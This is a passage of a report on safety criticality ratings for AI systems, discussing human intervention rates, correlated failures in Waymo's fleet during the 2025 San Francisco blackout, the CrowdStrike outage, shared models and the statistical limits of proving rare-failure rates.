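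A third pilot, by the company Doctronic, also covers renewals. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter objecting to it, arguing that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, including for side effects and new drug interactions (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for a later discussion with the board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another and that most disagreements carried only mild risk. Agreement between clinicians is a fairer benchmark than perfect agreement, since doctors often differ. But the result doesn't fully answer the board's objection, because a clinician who reviews the AI's file may miss the same thing as the AI if neither has examined the patient.

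### Measuring whether people can step in

A team that wants a lower criticality level because of human control should have to show how often people succeed when the system needs them. Each such occasion is a demand, as when a plant needs its shut-off function. A person succeeds by noticing the problem and doing the right thing in time. Hours of supervising a system that worked properly do not show this, since they may include no demands.

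For a medical AI, the team could plant known errors among realistic practice cases. Reviewers should have their usual caseload and interruptions, and should not know which cases contain errors or when to expect them. Planted errors should be rare, because an error in every fifth case would keep people more alert than their real work does. For a cockpit or control room, the simulator should reproduce the original fault and every alarm it causes, which Boeing's tests did not do.

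Suppose reviewers catch 368 of 400 planted errors, or 92%. The team could be 95% confident that reviewers catch at least about 89% of such errors. The team could then claim that review makes undetected errors about nine times rarer, which is slightly less than the minimum for a SIL 1 function. The result would apply only to errors like the planted ones. If reviewers caught nearly every wrong dose but missed half of the wrong diagnoses, the team should claim much less credit for diagnoses.

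Such tests can also support only limited claims about human reliability. To show that people fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, as the 737 MAX rating implied, a team would need about 30,000 demands without a failure. Few companies could run that many realistic trials, so most should not rely on a person for so large a reduction in risk.

When nobody can respond in time, the assessment should give no credit for human intervention, and the criticality level should rise accordingly. Designers then need to provide a machine fallback that they can test, as the proposed transferability classes for trucks require, or limit the damage the system can do, as Utah did by restricting the AI to creams and other skin treatments. Any credit for human intervention should lapse if the machine changes or the person's workload rises, because a remote assistant who reliably supervises five robotaxis may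 not be able to supervise twenty.

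## Is criticality a property of one system or of many together?

Remote staff who can look after a robotaxi fleet on an ordinary day may be unable to cope if every car needs them at once. Most criticality scales leave this out because they rate one function of one system at a time. That method works as long as systems fail separately, but robotaxis in a fleet share software, remote staff and a power grid, and thousands of companies may rely on the same AI model.

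### When the backups fail together

Common-cause failures limit how much extra backups can help. Suppose a plant has pressure sensors that each miss a dangerous rise one time in 100, and 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables them all, such as a technician miscalibrating them. Shared causes alone would then make all the sensors miss a dangerous rise one time in 2,000 (0.05 × 0.01), however many sensors the plant has.

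| Sensors | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 2,000 |

In theory, three sensors exceed the SIL 4 requirement, but in practice they only reach the SIL 3 band. The third sensor adds very little and the fourth almost nothing. The plant would benefit more from buying a different type of sensor, or having someone else calibrate the second one.

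The same thing can happen across a fleet, where it is harder to notice. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and each is stuck one-thousandth of the time. If they get stuck independently, the chance that ten or more are stuck at any moment is about one in 70 million. If they always get stuck together, the whole fleet blocks the streets for about nine hours a year. Each car has the same record in both cases, so a rating based on one car's record would be the same.

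### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. About 130,000 residents were affected, according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for the answer. The company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

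The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and at first they coped well. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were out by noon but that requests for confirmation did not far exceed their usual number until about 5 pm. Answers then took longer, and some cars waited at junctions. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

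Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes some ordinary traffic delays, so the dark signals did not cause every stop. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) seem to have confused stops with cars when they reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had to move two more.

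The stops disrupted emergency services and public transport. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Firefighters sent to the burning substation had to move a robotaxi to make room for other crews. A stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a second fire. Seven incidents involved public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late.

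Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, because a company can stop taking bookings at once but still has to clear the cars already on the street. SFMTA believes its records undercount the problem because staff were busy with the emergency, but it also finds it hard to separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout. Neither SFMTA nor Waymo reports that anyone was hurt because of a delay.

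A fleet can cope for hours and then face long delays when its cars request help faster than remote assistants can answer. In a made-up example, 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. If requests rise by two-thirds, to 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes.

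*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that outside experts first suspected the cars had lost their phone connection. Waymo later attributed the stalls to the backlog. Philip Koopman had told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. In early January, Waymo refused to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026). It disclosed the number of stops three weeks later.

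City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Waymo apologised for the disruption and said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. SFCTA notes that Waymo would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. By then, Waymo had added an alert that warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars there ask for help less often. It had also trained its hotline staff further and begun sorting problems by urgency.

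The city asked Waymo to connect its software directly to the fire department's "avoid the area" notices, but Waymo's representative would not commit at the hearing. The state rules adopted in April require fleets to leave an emergency area when officials order it. They also let the California DMV limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it.

### Which scale would have caught it

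Koopman and Widen had asked in 2024 what robotaxis would do if an earthquake or another disaster cut communications or the power to traffic lights. San Francisco also had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during an emergency without an effective response. The problem continued until the mayor sent a text message. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety agency, told Axios after the blackout that "California loses power all the time". A competent team could therefore have foreseen the event, so it is fair to ask what level it would have received on each scale.

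Engineers applying ISO 26262 would probably not have rated the stops at all, because each car stopped and waited as its designers intended. Even if a fault had caused the stops, the engineers would have scored one car at one junction and treated a fire engine behind it as a rare coincidence. But a blackout makes stopped cars and emergency calls more likely at the same time. The fire department received 58% more calls than usual in the 24 hours from that morning.

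ISO 21448 could have covered the wait for confirmation as a functional insufficiency, but it has no levels. The aviation scale has strict rules about shared causes, but they apply only within one aeroplane. The US military scale might have worked, because its definition of a system is broad enough to include a whole fleet and its remote staff. A team that defined the system that way could have listed "many cars block the streets during an emergency" as a hazard and rated it catastrophic, since someone waiting for an ambulance could die. However, the scale would not have required the team to use that definition.

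Of the industrial, automotive, aviation and military scales, only the automotive one clearly fails. Its users could have applied it correctly in 2025, using everything they could have known then, and still assigned too low a level. Koopman and Widen read its term for the thing under analysis as including the vehicle's support infrastructure, which would cover the remote staff, but they acknowledge that other readings are possible. Their own wider definition of risk explicitly covers correlated losses, so it would have included the blackout as a risk, but without giving it a level.

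### One update and 8.5 million computers

The CrowdStrike outage is a useful comparison because it did not involve AI. CrowdStrike sells security software that watches Windows computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file describing new kinds of attack. The software expected 20 inputs, but the file made it look for a 21st, so it read memory it should not have and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, and someone had to repair them one at a time.

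Microsoft estimated that the file disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego later checked which hospital services had disappeared from the internet that day. In *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, they reported disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, at least 239 dealt directly with patients. The researchers could not confirm that every affected hospital used CrowdStrike, and they did not measure whether patients were harmed. CrowdStrike disputed the study.

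A hospital could have rated its patient records highly critical and kept a spare server for them. If both servers ran CrowdStrike's software, the update could have disabled both, as the wrong calibration did to the pressure sensors. The security program itself would probably have had no criticality level, because it protected servers rather than treating patients. It became critical because so many organisations had installed it and received the update at nearly the same time.

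The way CrowdStrike released the update therefore mattered at least as much as its contents. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, and waited an hour, it would have disabled about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, and it has since begun to do so for these smaller files as well. A developer can also release updates to a widely used AI model in stages, although a model that has become slightly worse at its job is much harder to notice than a computer that won't start.

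### Tight coupling and complex interactions

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used two properties to recognise systems in which small failures combine into large accidents. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part quickly reaches the others, and people have little slack or time to stop it. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't readily understand. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are.

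Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, adapted his criteria for grading AI systems. An assessor rates how tightly the AI is coupled to its surroundings and how complex the interactions are, and reads the risk of a system accident from a table:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
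| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Nuclear power stations and chemical plants are complex and tightly coupled. Dams and railways are tightly coupled but fairly simple. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so a bad decision in one department rarely stops the others.

An accident risk grade has to be paired with a separate estimate of the damage. Williams and Yampolskiy gave a robot vacuum cleaner's movements a medium accident risk but put the possible damage at a few hundred dollars. But a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person.

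Perrow's criteria fit the blackout well. Ordinary drivers are loosely coupled, since one person's hesitation at a junction makes little difference across town. Waymo's cars were coupled through the remote staff who answered their requests. On a normal day the staff had time to spare, so nobody would have noticed the coupling, but the blackout used up that time. A fleet's criticality grade should therefore reflect the worst day it could plausibly face.

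Acting on the grade is harder. For a risk of medium or above, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend simplifying the system around the AI and adding central control. But central control also tightens coupling, as they explain in their summary of Perrow, and Waymo's remote staff were a form of central control. The ratings also depend on the rater, because interactions that look complex to a newcomer may seem simple to an experienced operator.

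Other researchers have objected that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for many years without a major accident, helped by constant training, spare capacity and staff who can make decisions on the spot. Even if an accident is eventually inevitable, that hardly matters when it is likely to take longer to happen than the system's working life. Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, are worth assessing in a fleet, but two assessors using them wouldn't reliably agree on a level of criticality.

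### The same model in many places

A fleet belongs to one company, which can at least see all of it. A popular AI model may sit inside products from thousands of companies that know nothing about one another. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe four ways in which this can harm a whole sector or society:

- One model fails in the many places that use it.
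- Several models fail together, for example because their developers trained them on similar data.
- A model becomes part of a large online platform, which spreads its mistakes or amplifies them.
- Institutions such as courts, banks or police forces build a model into their decisions.

The four also differ in how easy they are to fix. A company can correct one model, but several models with the same weakness have no common owner who could correct them all, and a customer who switches from one to another as a precaution may gain nothing.

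Hacker and colleagues judge systemic risk by the scale of the damage, whether it is reversible, how it spreads, and whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of the individual harms. Job applications illustrate the last criterion. Suppose five employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and 1,000 qualified people apply to all five. If the employers use five programs whose errors are unrelated, about one applicant in 100,000 is wrongly rejected by all five, so probably none of the 1,000 are. If all five use the same model and it always makes the same mistake about the same person, every employer wrongly rejects the same 100 people.

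Both cases produce 500 wrongful rejections in total, and an audit of any one employer would find the same 10%, so adding up the individual errors doesn't reveal the difference. Five employers who share a model will probably use different instructions and job descriptions, which would weaken the effect in practice, but auditing each employer separately can't show by how much.

Sometimes it is right to add losses together, but it is hard to decide which ones. Suppose a faulty model costs each customer $5 and reaches three million of them in a day. Each loss is trivial, but the total of $15 million is above the $10 million threshold for a catastrophic loss on the US military scale. If any losses could be added together, though, nearly every popular product would eventually count as critical. A workable rule would be to add up the harm that one cause could do before somebody stopped it. One faulty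 update would then count as one event, while a year of unrelated mistakes by the same product would not. The rule would also reward companies that can detect and withdraw a bad update quickly.

Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act's capability-based definition of systemic risk is too narrow, because a less capable model embedded deep in critical infrastructure could do more damage than a powerful one that few people use. They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act is slightly broader than this criticism suggests, because it also lets the European Commission consider how many businesses and other users a model has, but mainly as evidence that the model is among the most capable.

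### Regimes that already rate dependence

Defenders of the existing concepts can reply that engineers and regulators have dealt with dependent failures for decades. IEC 61508 requires engineers to estimate the beta factor, the share of failures that have a common cause. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, suggests treating AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming independence. This would extend the existing practice, but the paper does not estimate how strong the dependence would be.

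Since the 2008 crisis, international financial regulators have graded the largest banks as whole organisations, scoring them on their size, their links to other institutions, how hard they would be to replace, their complexity and their business across borders. The score places each bank in a band, and higher bands require more extra capital, from 1% to 3.5%. Criticality levels with set requirements can therefore apply to many systems together, not just to one function at a time.

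Financial regulators now apply similar reasoning to technology suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European supervisors can designate a supplier as critical. They consider how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important the firms that depend on it are, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. Supervisors can then inspect the supplier and recommend changes. The first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

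In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the government had still not designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate the most important AI and cloud providers.

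Both laws are broad enough to cover an AI developer that sells its model to banks as a service, but the first EU list included no company that mainly develops AI models. A bank that uses a model through Microsoft's cloud gets some indirect protection, because supervisors can examine whether that cloud keeps running. Questions about outages and replacements suit a data centre, but supervisors would also need to ask whether the model could give hundreds of banks the same wrong answer without any outage.

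These two regimes also cover only finance, so no one would have used them to designate Waymo's remote assistance as critical to San Francisco's ambulances, or CrowdStrike as critical to hospitals. The reply is therefore right in principle, but most uses of AI still have no regime that rates dependence in this way.

### Testing a whole fleet

SFMTA wants robotaxi companies to write emergency plans, update them as fleets grow, and rehearse them with the city, first in tabletop exercises and then on the road if the city asks. The duties it proposes would increase with fleet size. Waymo argued in a January filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the regulator needed to address, because it had already identified improvements. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Cummings both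 favour extra permit requirements above a certain fleet size. Koopman also wants proof that companies could handle an earthquake.

A stress test could settle whether fleets need their own criticality level. Waymo could replay the blackout in a simulator with 400, 800 and 1,600 cars, using its real staffing levels, and measure how long the cars delay ambulances. If twice as many cars cause about twice the delay, regulators can rate one car and multiply by the size of the fleet. If the delay grows much faster, as the queue of requests suggests, that method will underrate any fleet of significant size. Further runs could also cut the phone network or add the emergency calls expected after an earthquake. An independent body should choose some of these conditions so that the company can't prepare only for a repeat of the blackout.

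Regulators already treat fleets as a unit once something has gone wrong. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, because of what police called a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). China then suspended new permits for Baidu's competitors as well (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026). In November, California banned all Waymo cars from its freeways after three of them drove into a construction closure and another incident involved police vehicles. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

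Later that month Waymo paused its Bay Area service before a forecast storm (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). This was cautious and probably right, but it meant that nobody found out whether the changes made since the blackout would have worked. That is a good reason to test them in a simulator, especially since Waymo would have no warning to pause service before an earthquake.

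Shared AI models need a different test. Suppose a hospital uses one model to suggest drug doses and a second, from another company, to check them, and each is wrong in 2% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about four of 10,000 cases. The hospital could run both models on 10,000 past cases with known answers and count how often both are wrong. If that happens in 100 cases, the second model has caught only half of the first one's 200 errors, and the hospital should claim a twofold reduction in risk instead of the fiftyfold reduction it would get if the errors were independent.

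## Can the required confidence be shown without a record?

A hospital needs only 10,000 past cases to study errors that occur in about 1% of them. But the strictest criticality levels allow failures so rarely that a similar test would take longer than a human lifetime. Aviation therefore relies on knowledge of how a system works as well as on tests, but engineers know much less about how a machine-learned system works.

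### Three billion hours

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Suppose engineers see no failure in that time and want to know how high λ could still be. At 95% confidence, they rule out every rate that would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, they can say that

λ < 3 / T.

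| Rate to show, per hour | Where it applies | Hours without failure | Time with 1,000 copies running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million | SIL 3; hazardous failures in aircraft | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million | SIL 4; ASIL D hardware | 300 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | Catastrophic failures in aircraft | 3 billion | 342 years |

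One failure during the test raises the last requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If the engineers then fix the fault, the system is slightly different, and strictly speaking the count of test hours starts again.

Even the easier rows are demanding. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that test conditions must be a random sample of real use, which is not the same as using the system at random. Someone also has to judge every result correctly, and conditions must stay the same over time, which they don't if, for example, memory slowly fills up. They consider this hard even for a failure rate of one in 1,000.

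### What driverless cars have shown

Robotaxis have the longest public record of any system that relies on machine learning to keep people safe. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver in five American cities. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), Waymo calculated that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. The fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, as El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported in October.

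The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an independent study in July. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That advantage is smaller than the one in Waymo's own study, but the two studies counted different kinds of crash. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) named Austin as an exception. Austin's result is less certain than the total because it covers only part of the 50 million miles, but Waymo also had repeated trouble with school buses there.

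Waymo counted 841 fewer injury crashes than expected, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so the bigger worry is whether the comparison is fair. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while robotaxi companies must report even trivial ones. This would make Waymo look worse than it is, unless the analysts have already corrected for it.

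Empty cars bias the comparison the other way, making Waymo's driving look safer. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. If half of all injury crashes hurt only people inside the car in question, and half of Waymo's miles everywhere are empty, Waymo would have a quarter fewer injury crashes without driving any better. The expected number would then be about 770, and Waymo's 185 crashes would still be 76% fewer. The figure for pedestrians, 93% fewer crashes, doesn't have this problem, because an empty car can injure a pedestrian as badly as an occupied one.

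Deaths are much harder to judge. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. If the benchmark is 10, a fleet needs 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show at 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. At its current pace, Waymo would have passed that distance between July and September 2026. But Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" combines deaths with injuries. One fatal crash would also raise the required distance to about 470 million miles, and two would raise it to about 630 million. Fatal crashes caused by other drivers count too, because the human figure includes them.

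Matching the safety of human drivers may not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenfold improvement would be a disaster, because driverless cars would still kill 320 people a year in Germany. They suggest that the public may demand cars 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At 200 million miles a year, Waymo would need 15 years without a fatal crash to show a tenfold improvement and 150 years to show a hundredfold one.

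| Outcome | What the driverless record supports |
|---|---|
| Crashes of all kinds | Clearly fewer than human drivers, with a possible exception in Austin |
| Injuries | Far fewer, even after a large allowance for empty cars |
| Serious injuries | Far fewer, on the company's own figures |
| Deaths | At best, no worse than human drivers |
| Many deaths from one cause, such as a faulty update | Almost nothing |

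Even this record overstates the evidence for any one version of Waymo's software, because the company has changed it many times. If one version lasts a quarter, it drives about 50 million miles. If a kind of crash has never happened, those miles by themselves can show only that its rate is below 60 per billion miles, which is six times the human rate of fatal accidents. Miles from earlier versions count only to the extent that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, and the school-bus update changed it.

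### Two papers from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 showed how little testing can do for the most critical software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that it would need more hours of testing than any realistic programme could provide. Having separate teams write two programs for the same job, an approach they also examined, doesn't remove the need for this testing. The approach relies on at least one program being right, but programs written by separate teams often fail on the same difficult inputs. The only direct way to show that the two fail together rarely enough is to test the pair for billions of hours.

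Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. Suppose somebody starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After n hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another m hours is

n / (n + m).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. The same formula gives a 16% chance that a kind of accident unseen in Waymo's 271 million miles would happen in the next 50 million. Littlewood and Strigini examined the other evidence engineers usually offer, including good development practice and experience with similar products, and found that none of it came close to supplying the missing confidence. They suggested that society should sometimes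 refuse to depend on systems whose safety nobody can demonstrate.

Aviation relied on these systems because engineers could examine the designs for faults, and a fault that isn't there cannot cause a failure. The safety record since then suggests that this confidence was largely justified, although nobody could have proved it beforehand.

Learned systems weaken this substitute because their developers develop the behaviour by experiment, using a large but limited set of examples. An engineer can read an autopilot's code and explain why it will never command a steep dive in level flight, but she can read every number in a trained network and still be unable to explain why it will never mistake a lorry for the sky. Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI are meant to solve this problem, but Bloomfield and Rushby call them speculative.

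### Starting with some confidence

Littlewood and Strigini's formula assumes that the assessor starts with no knowledge. Conservative Bayesian inference instead combines test results with earlier evidence, and makes the least favourable assumption about everything the evidence does not settle.

Suppose engineers have studied a braking controller and are 95% confident that it has no dangerous fault. They run it for 1,000 hours and it doesn't fail. If it does have a fault, they don't know how often the fault causes failures. One that showed up every ten hours would almost certainly have appeared in the test, and one that shows up every million hours is unlikely to cause trouble soon. The worst case for the next 1,000 hours lies in between, at about one failure in 1,400 hours:

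1. A controller with this fault has a 49% chance of passing the test.
2. The chance that the controller passes and is faulty is 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.0245. The chance that it passes and is sound is 0.95.
3. After a clean test, the chance that it is faulty is therefore 0.0245 / 0.9745, or 2.5%.
4. A faulty controller has a 51% chance of failing in the next 1,000 hours, so the overall chance of failure is about 1.3%.

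The same calculation for other starting points gives the following results, each after 1,000 hours without failure.

| Confidence beforehand that there is no dangerous fault | Chance of failure in the next 1,000 hours | Chance of failure in the next 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | Up to 17% | Up to 40% |
| 95% | Up to 1.3% | Up to 3.6% |
| 99% | Up to 0.3% | Up to 0.7% |

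This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb that n hours without failure, on top of strong prior evidence, support confidence in about 10n more failure-free hours. They use the rule to justify putting a new system into service gradually. If a manufacturer expects its first few aircraft to fly 100,000 hours in the first year, it needs only 10,000 hours of testing. The first year's flying then supports a larger fleet in the second year, and so on.

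Philip Koopman has criticised this kind of gradual release when a company bases it only on tests and accumulating miles. He accepts it when there is justified confidence from the start, but points out that the first customers still face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that even the early risk is low enough to be acceptable. That risk may be fair to an airline passenger who can look up how new the aircraft is, but pedestrians can't choose whether the robotaxis they encounter are new.

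The table also shows that most of the confidence comes from what the engineer believed before the test. An engineer who is 95% sure that there is no fault already puts the chance of ever seeing a failure at 5% or less. The test lowers the risk to about a quarter of that over the next 1,000 hours, but only to 3.6% over 10,000 hours. If the engineer had no good reason to be 95% sure, nearly all of the confidence after the test is unjustified too.

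A long line of earlier products would be good evidence for such a figure. A company that has built 20 braking controllers by the same method, with no dangerous fault found in any of them, has some grounds for 95% confidence in the next one. An AI developer whose new model differs greatly from its last one lacks those grounds. An image classifier known to be wrong once in 1,000 times has no chance of being free of faults, so the calculation can't be applied to it. Assessors could start instead from confidence that the error rate is below some limit, but they would then need evidence that it is. A failure budget of the kind Braband and Schäbe proposed sets such a limit but doesn't provide that evidence.

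### Conditions the record does not cover

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. Waymo's 271 million miles come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, where it seldom snows. Suppose a robotaxi has one serious failure per billion miles on clear roads and one per million miles in snow. If one mile in 10,000 is snowy, snow adds only 0.1 failures per billion miles, too few to notice in the total. In a city where one mile in 20 is snowy, the same car has about 51 failures per billion miles. The testing bound applies to each condition separately, so 3,000 snowy miles without a failure show only that the rate in snow is below one in 1,000 miles, however many clear miles the fleet has driven.

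*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) makes this argument about machine learning in general. Developers usually test a model on examples held back from the same collection they trained it on, so the results are weak evidence of how it will perform on other kinds of input. To measure how quickly performance falls, Lohn degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening or covering part of the picture, at ten strengths each, and tested five image-recognition networks on them. In most cases, accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing. Many small obstructions, like falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large obstruction that hid the same area.

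Lohn found the same gradual decline in published results for a speech recognition system. On clear recordings of people reading the news, the system got 3.1% of words wrong, while human listeners got 5.0% wrong. On noisy recordings, the system got 21.6% wrong and the humans 11.8%. Someone who had tested only the clear recordings would have wrongly chosen the system over human listeners for a noisy control room.

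Lohn suggested a scale for unfamiliarity, running from inputs like the training data to inputs "very far" from them. Certifiers would estimate how often inputs at each step occur in real use and set a required performance for that step. This would fill a gap in the existing levels, although somebody would still have to think of the unfamiliar conditions, as with any list of hazards. He was less hopeful about software that merely detects an unfamiliar input, because detection helps only if the system has something safe to do next.

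The networks Lohn tested are now outdated, and breadth of training has proved to matter a great deal. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared two image models that each recognised 76% of ordinary test photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, one model was right 25% of the time, while the other, which had learned from a far wider range of pictures and captions, was right 60% of the time. Newer models may therefore cope with unfamiliar conditions much better than Lohn's did. But a buyer could not have learned from the ordinary test which model to trust, because both scored the same.

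More recent evidence from driverless cars is mixed. El Español reported that Waymo's safety advantage had not shrunk as its fleet grew, but that the company now has to prove itself outside its home market. Austin was an exception in the IIHS results, so a good record in one city may not carry over to the next.

### Can anyone rank the risks correctly?

Assessors also have to assign each hazard the right level, and on many scales they do this by placing its frequency and severity on a grid called a risk matrix. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox proved that a risk matrix can rank risks worse than ranking them at random.

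His argument uses the simplest possible matrix, with probability and severity each on a scale from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. A risk in the upper half on both scales is "high", one in the upper half on only one is "medium", and one in the lower half on both is "low". He then considers risks whose severity falls as their probability rises, so that the two always add up to 0.75.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Expected loss (probability × severity) | Rating |
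|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| In the middle | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The middle risk has the largest expected loss but gets the lowest rating. Every "medium" risk along this line has an expected loss below 0.125, and every "low" risk has one of at least 0.125, so the matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order. A manager who spent money on the medium risks first would do worse than one who chose at random.

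Real hazards often follow this pattern, because people tend to fix or ban the causes of accidents that are both common and severe. AI seems likely to follow it too, with many small mistakes and a remote chance of disaster. Still, Cox's proof does not show that every scale is unreliable. A matrix with more cells makes smaller errors, and a matrix can rank well when frequency and severity rise together. The US military's software matrix leaves out probability, so the proof does not apply to it. The proof applies most directly where assessors grade frequency and severity in a few broad classes, as carmakers do.

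A scale is also useful only if different people arrive at the same level, and some evidence from software security is discouraging. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* looked at 27 flaws that an Anthropic model had found and rated. Fourteen of the severity ratings did not match, and 13 of those were too high. In one case the model rated a flaw critical, an outside security firm rated it high, and the makers of the affected software rated it medium because an attacker would already need a powerful credential and could only read data. Severity is hard to judge from source code alone because the code does not show how customers will install a program or who will have access to it.

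Even one person can rate the same software flaw differently at different times. Julia Wunder and colleagues studied users of the standard scoring system for such flaws in 2023. When they later asked 59 of those users to score the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings.

Engineers who assign safety levels usually work in teams, with a detailed description of one plant or vehicle, so they may well do better. But on the automotive scale, even small disagreements can change the level assigned. If two teams differ by one class on exposure and one on controllability, one can arrive at ASIL D and the other at ASIL B. Few companies given only the ASIL B rating would pay to meet ASIL D.

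### Proofs written by AI

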